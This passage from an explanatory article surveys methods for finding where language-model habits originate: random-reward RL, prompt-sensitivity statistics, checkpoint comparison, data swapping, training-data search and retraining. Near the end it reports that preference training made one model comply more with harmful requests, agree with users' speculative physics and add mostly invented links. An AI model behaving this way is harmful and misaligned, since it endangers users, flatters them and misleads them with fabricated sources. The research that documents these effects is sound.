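Wu and colleagues combine clipping, which could explain why a random reward strengthens likely text, with contamination, which could explain why that text contains right answers. The tokens of a remembered solution may have probabilities of around 85%, where clipping's upper limit never applies. On the ten-step arithmetic, a typical token had a probability of about 50%, so clipping lets it move between 40% and 60%, and random updates within that range cancel on average.

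A model that writes code for a familiar problem may be partly recalling a solution from its pretraining text. When Wu and colleagues read some of Qwen's correct responses to incomplete problems, they found coherent reasoning and even Python code. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining text included benchmark problems with detailed solutions.

Later papers disagree about how much memory matters. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and traces the recall to particular layers of the network. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A switch to code or a better answer format could also cause this change, so the study assumes part of what it needs to prove.

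Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that contamination cannot fully explain such gains. Their Llama result conflicts with those of Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation; in the first version, they had left the exact mechanism to future work. They also state in the new abstract that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any real improvement in ability.

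A direct test would control the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain four versions of a model, adding the benchmark problems to the data for the first, code solutions to unrelated problems for the second, both for the third and neither for the fourth. They would then train each version on random rewards several times, because results can vary by chance from run to run.

### Skinner's pigeons

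In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner argued that each bird repeated whatever movement it happened to be making when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be making that movement when food next arrived.

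In both Skinner's experiment and training with random rewards, a habit grew although the reward did not depend on it. But Skinner's feedback loop should not work in GRPO. Food strengthened whatever came before it, so a frequent movement coincided with food more often and became more frequent still. With random rewards, GRPO penalises a frequent habit as much as it rewards it. Shao and colleagues therefore need clipping to explain a consistent change, and Skinner's experiment had no equivalent of clipping.

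The pigeons' habits also arose differently from the model's. Random rewards with clipping strengthened something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did in most of its solutions. None of the pigeons' movements had been noticeable before the regular feeding began, and different birds acquired different ones. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food stopped, but later took up walking instead when Skinner extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food. The pigeons are more like the runs without clipping, which went different ways by chance.

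Skinner noted that the food was not entirely independent of behaviour. Pigeons act in a fairly uniform way after eating, so a clock set to 15 seconds tends to reward the few movements that are common at that moment. Later researchers questioned whether accidental reward explained the habits. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and outlined a stimulus-substitution hypothesis, which Timberlake and Lucas (1985) contrast with Skinner's account. Under this hypothesis, signals of food come to evoke the same behaviour as food itself. The habits would then come from the bird's existing repertoire, much as Wu and colleagues trace Qwen's gains to what it had learned in pretraining.

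### Training with correct rewards

Random rewards made code more common, so a habit can grow during reinforcement learning even if the reward does not favour it. A second run with random rewards can help check for this. If the habit grows just as much in that run, the information in the original reward was not needed to produce it.

Unlike random rewards, correct rewards do more than strengthen existing habits. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose sharply at first, then fell as its solutions in words became more accurate, whereas with random rewards it kept rising. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME exam, and only they reliably improved the model on new arithmetic problems.

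Information about which answers were correct may have contributed more than the 7.7-point difference between the gain from random rewards (21.4 points) and the gain from rewarding correct answers (29.1 points). The two kinds of training may have led the model to some of the same answers in different ways, and if the MATH-500 problems were in the pretraining data, the scores understate any difference in ability on new problems.

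A separate question is how far correct rewards can take a model beyond its original abilities. Beating the original model's best of 16 attempts on the arithmetic problems is some evidence of new ability, but the original model might have produced equally good answers in a thousand attempts. The runs by Shao and colleagues were also short, about a day each on eight processors, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training that AI companies can afford.

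## Methods for telling a learned disposition from a prompt effect

Before researchers look for the origin of a habit, they have to establish that the model has it. Many reports of odd behaviour rest on a single prompt, and anyone can check them by rewording the prompt. Finding which training stage produced the habit requires saved checkpoints, and testing the effect of particular data requires retraining a model. A training run with random rewards can show that a habit grows without any information from the reward.

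### Repeating a test with different wordings

Suppose researchers want to know whether two models tend to end their answers with an offer of further help. They write five prompts that ask for the same thing in different words and sample 100 responses to each. The invented figures below show how often each model makes the offer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
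|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 58% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Model B | 10% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 20% |

Some of this variation is chance. If a model shows a behaviour with probability p, its rate in n responses has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a probability of 60% and 100 responses, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points. Model A's five rates have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is no more than chance would produce. For Model B, sampling alone would produce about 3 points, but the rates have a standard deviation of about 29, so the wording must matter.

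The two sources can be separated because their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of the observed rates ≈ variance from wording + variance from sampling

For B, the observed variance is 812, and sampling accounts for about 10 of it. The remaining 802 comes from wording and corresponds to a standard deviation of 28 points. For A, the observed variance is 14.5, less than the roughly 24 that sampling alone would give, so the best estimate of the effect of wording is zero.

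Model A therefore has a general disposition over this set of prompts, if 60% is higher than the rate in the stated comparison. Model B does not, since 70 of its 100 offers came from one prompt. It may still have a learned disposition limited to prompts of that kind, like the agreement that appears only when a user states an opinion. To find out, the researchers would have to test variations of prompt 2.

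Collecting more responses would not make up for using only five prompts. If the researchers treated B's 500 responses as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points for its average. Based on the differences between prompts, the standard error is almost 13 points, because another set of five might contain nothing like prompt 2. Even for A, five prompts are too few to rule out a true standard deviation of about 10 points between wordings.

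With too few responses per prompt, sampling noise can look like an effect of wording. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' outputs are, compared its usual prompt with five rewordings. The rank correlation between the models' orders under two different wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. But each model gave only ten responses to each rewording, and the paper notes that sampling noise may explain some of the disagreement. With ten responses per prompt, Model A's sampling noise would be 15 points.

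Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise but also hides the rates, because Model A might then make the offer every time on all five prompts.

The main confound in this method is the choice of prompts. If one person or one model wrote them all, they may share a phrase that produces the behaviour, which would make the tendency look general when it isn't. A rewording can also change the task. For example, adding "for a friend" to "Summarise this" makes a chattier summary more appropriate.

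Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used this kind of design to check claims that language models share the values of particular cultures. They put ten questions from an international survey to 12 models, under 30 system prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also sampled each model ten times on a single prompt. For each model and question, they then calculated

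(standard deviation between samples + standard deviation between wordings) / standard deviation between models

This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough valid answers. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national values, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. The tendency the models shared was much more robust than the position of any one model. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that gave enough answers to be placed on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression.

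A ratio above 1 means that one answer to one wording cannot reliably place a model. The model may still have a disposition, and an average over many wordings is a much steadier measure of it. If answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 30 wordings has a standard error of 0.18. The ratio also leaves out refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about abortion and homosexuality under every prompt, but the calculation treats these consistent refusals as missing data.

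### Prompt formats and the scoring of answers

Changing only a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitalization, spacing and separators in prompts such as "Passage: … Answer: …", testing ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of worked examples, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the gap.

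Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Two Llama 2 models were compared, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in a different one. Comparing models in a single format could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Two years later, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. In one common method, the model never writes an answer. Instead, a program compares the probabilities the model gives each permitted answer immediately after the prompt and picks the highest. If the model would have begun with "The correct answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to what it would have chosen. Other programs search a written answer for an exact string and mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

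Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

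Human raters checked some of the answers and mostly agreed with the judge model. Their ratings also show that the correctness of individual answers can change with the template even when the average stays steady. On 86% of the science questions they checked, Gemma 2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set, this was true of only 52%. The changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

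For mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge model's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) still compares probabilities but scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. This reduced the gaps between models' scores in English and Spanish, including for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Judge models are sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of the same grading instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement across the versions averaged 0.47 for judging whether answers were correct and 0.28 for rating open-ended responses. Human annotators who worked from the same versions reached 0.80.

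When the judges were rerun with the same instructions at a temperature near zero, agreement between runs was 0.89, so the wording caused most of the disagreement. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement was only 0.39, so sampling noise could easily be mistaken for an effect of wording.

This does not invalidate the result for Gemma 2, because Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions the same while they varied the models' prompts. Different instructions might have raised or lowered all the scores, but would not by themselves have created differences between the templates. The judge's instructions matter more when a study reports a rate, such as the share of responses that are sycophantic. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts were more reliable when combined across several versions of the instructions.

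*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad study, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy from any one change of that kind, in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
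|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases barely affected any of these models except GPT-5, which fits the argument that rigid scoring had exaggerated the problem. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier. Typos lowered every model's accuracy. Reasoning step by step helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing the average drop from 2.8 to 2.4 points for the word-level changes with the largest effects.

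Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part of the variance comes from questions that a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. It made up over a quarter of the total for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so they treat this part as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. With enough versions of each question, nearly all the variance would fall within questions, even though the wording had no effect. Running each version several times would reveal this.

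Most of this research measures accuracy, while many of the tendencies in the earlier sections concern style or opinion. A model that answers science questions equally well in 12 formats may still change its tone or stated values from one format to the next, so researchers have to test the tendency itself across many prompts.

### Comparing checkpoints

A tendency that survives rewording could have arisen at any stage of training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage can help narrow down where it arose, as long as everything but the weights stays the same.

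The main confound is the chat template. Prompts for post-trained models usually contain special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and some templates also insert a default system prompt. A base model normally receives plain text. Comparing the two models in their usual formats therefore changes the prompt as well as the weights. The invented figures below show the share of responses with a given behaviour.

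| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 25% |
| Post-trained model | 15% | 40% |

The base model on plain text and the post-trained model in its template differ by 30 points. The new weights add 5 points when both models get plain text and 15 when both use the template. Neither of these two figures is more correct, because the effect of the weights depends on the format. Reporting the rates for both models in both formats avoids having to choose between them.

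A base model's score in the chat template may be hard to interpret, since the model may never have seen the template's markers. Qwen's base models, for example, did much worse on mathematics in the official chat format. One solution is to use a task that both the base and the tuned model can do as plain text. Juzek and Ward did this by having both versions of Llama 3.2 continue half-finished abstracts.

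Another method is to compare two post-trained checkpoints that use the same template. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO on Dolci, the public data behind OLMo 3's post-training. The model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, and the shared template can't explain the difference.

Researchers can also vary the prompt across checkpoints. OpenAI tracked the rate of goblin mentions through training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. By contrast, the test that suppressed OLMo 3's reasoning changed the prompt of a finished model.

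Even with identical prompts, a base model's low rate can mislead. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those found in people. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the human error. For belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base models OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03 on valid arguments. After their developers fine-tuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

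Fine-tuning appears to have created both biases. But a base model that doesn't follow the question and answers more or less at random will also score close to zero, whatever it has learned. The comparison also can't show why the two models moved in opposite directions, since they differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

### Training with one ingredient changed

Itzhak and colleagues separated these two causes by swapping the fine-tuning data. OLMo had originally been fine-tuned on a collection of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on both datasets. After training on Flan, OLMo's negative score should move towards T5's positive score if the fine-tuning data determine the direction of the bias, but stay negative if the base model does.

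They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Without these repeats, a difference between two models could be due to chance in a single run. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another, and bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. Averaging over the seeds helped, but the averages still matched the original fine-tuned models only moderately, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

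To measure biases, the researchers compared each model's answers to pairs of prompts. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, one prompt asked what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score was the rescaled difference between the two answers. Each model had a list of scores for 32 biases, and the researchers calculated how far apart the lists were.

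| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 12% |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 4% |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1% |

Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. For the certainty effect (a preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias on valid arguments, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model after the fine-tuning data was swapped. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning only modifies them.

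The comparison supports the claim that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data. But two models with the same base were still nearly as far apart as two with different bases, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model explains most of the pattern. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios, grouping by fine-tuning data was also statistically significant, so those data had some effect of their own.

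"Pretraining" here also includes more than the training text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size too, and any of these factors could have caused the difference. The researchers note that pretraining one design on two collections of text would be a cleaner test, but far more expensive. They also fine-tuned with LoRA, which may have preserved more of the base model's biases than full fine-tuning would.

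A second comparison partly addresses these objections. It used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike in design and which other developers had already fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and on a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. These models also grouped by base model. But neither comparison varied preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to habits learned from a reward.

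### Searching the training data for a match

Swapping whole datasets can show that one of them matters, but not which of its examples are responsible. When the training data are public, researchers can search them for likely sources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds every passage in a model's response that also occurs word for word in its training data. For one OLMo 2 model, those data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

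The tool avoids reading through all the training text for every response by using an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with the passage. The tool runs this search from every token of the response at once, keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

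In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo may not have learned the sentence from that document, since similar sentences probably occur in many others. It might have written the same thing without ever seeing this one. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of the output.

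A match can even mislead researchers about the direction of training's effect, because if the phrase comes from the rejected response in a preference pair, DPO will have made it less likely. The lack of a match doesn't rule out an influence, because a model could learn to write about lighthouse keepers from a thousand stories without repeating a sentence from any of them. Matches are more informative when researchers compare their frequency with a suitable baseline, such as the number found in human stories of the same length.

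Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how much the loss on a particular output would change if one example had been missing from the training data, without retraining the model. For n training examples, the usual approximation is

change in loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(output) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

An influence function gives a large result when the same weights matter to both the output and the training example, as in the formula for how a reward on one response affects another. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Liu and colleagues think influence functions require too much computation for training data with trillions of tokens.

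The estimates are also meant for small changes to the training data. If 3,000 stories mention lighthouses, removing any one of them would hardly affect the model, because the other 2,999 would have the same effect. Adding up the 3,000 tiny influences may therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of removing all the stories.

### Predicting what a model will learn

Bhalla and colleagues instead examined preference data before training and predicted what DPO would change. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as bold text or a refusal.

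In their main analysis, they grouped related features and counted how often each group was active in the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci. They predicted that features more common in the preferred responses would become more common after DPO. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and measured the same features in responses generated before and after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). Separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so a model had little to learn from.

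Some of the predictions were of unwanted behaviour. The data favoured complying with certain unsafe requests, and after training the model refused harmful requests less often. The data also favoured agreeing with users' speculative ideas about physics and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. Both became more common, and most of the links were invented.

A prediction made before training is better evidence than a match found afterwards, because it can fail. But it doesn't show which feature of the preferred responses was responsible. Interventions against one kind of formatting usually reduced other kinds too, so the model had not learned them separately. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, and the predictions might be less accurate for other prompts.

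### Removing data and retraining

A stronger test, like the one suggested for OLMo's lighthouse stories, is to remove the suspected data and train again. This compares the model's output with and without the data, while a search can only suggest what difference the data made. The invented figures below show how often a model's stories contain a lighthouse after different training runs.

| Data removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
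|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random stories | 49% | 52% | 46% | 49% |
| 3,000 stories with lighthouses | 31% | 35% | 30% | 32% |

Removing random stories controls for the smaller amount of data, and the three seeds show how much the rate varies by chance. Here the lighthouse stories raised the rate by about 17 points. The remaining 32% must have another source, such as stories the filter missed or the pretraining text.

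To study formatting, Bhalla and colleagues identified the tokens in the preference data associated with features such as bold text and tables, and left them out of DPO. With some ways of identifying the tokens, formatting fell most of the way back to its rate before DPO, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that those tokens had caused the increase in formatting during DPO.

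The method worked less well for fan fiction with questionable content. The researchers searched the preference data for telltale patterns and removed the matching examples, but DPO still made such stories somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to write such stories, and that other preference examples, perhaps on related subjects, strengthened the habit. The filter may also have missed some relevant examples. When a behaviour persists after data are removed, it is therefore hard to tell whether those data had no effect or something else was enough to produce it.

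In the opposite experiment, which adds data, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins, and added preference pairs in which the preferred response mentioned them. Goblins then appeared in about half of the responses to one set of test prompts. A small share of examples can therefore be enough to create a habit. A similar habit in another model may still have begun differently, since a reward or an earlier model's responses could have the same effect.

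Removing training examples also changes more than the feature being studied. Stories about lighthouses may be shorter or gentler than others, so deleting them could alter a model's style as well as its settings. Replacing "lighthouse" with "windmill" in the same stories would test the effect of the word alone. Researchers can repeat fine-tuning several times on a small model, but few can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large one. A result from a small model may not hold for a larger model trained on different data.

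### What outsiders can do with closed models

Users of a closed model can vary the prompt and sample repeatedly. Sclar and colleagues developed a way to search prompt formats without access to the weights. It uses half of a fixed computing budget to look for the format with the highest accuracy and half to look for the one with the lowest, testing promising formats more often. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats at an average cost of less than $10 per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points.

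A company can change the model behind a name without announcing it, so when testing a model, researchers need to record its exact version and the date, and repeat some of the early prompts at the end. Nguyen and Ahmad compared earlier and later answers from commercial models in this way and saw no drift. They note that OpenAI lets users set a random seed but Anthropic does not. The Claude model they tested gave identical answers in all ten repeats because its settings were deterministic, so the repeats do not show how much its answers vary in ordinary use.

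Comparing two versions of a closed model shows whether a behaviour has changed, but not why, because the company may have altered the training data, rewards, system prompt and output filtering between releases. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which is how one experiment trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Fine-tuning can show how additional data would change the model, but not where its existing tendencies came from.

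Outsiders studying a closed model can conclude at most that a particular version of the service, on certain dates and over a stated set of prompts, showed a behaviour more often than some comparison did. If an open model acquired the same habit from its fine-tuning examples, they may suspect the same cause, but the closed model could have acquired it differently. Only the company can trace the habit to its source. A developer with a model's complete training data could use OLMoTrace on it, and OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward relied on training records that only OpenAI could see.
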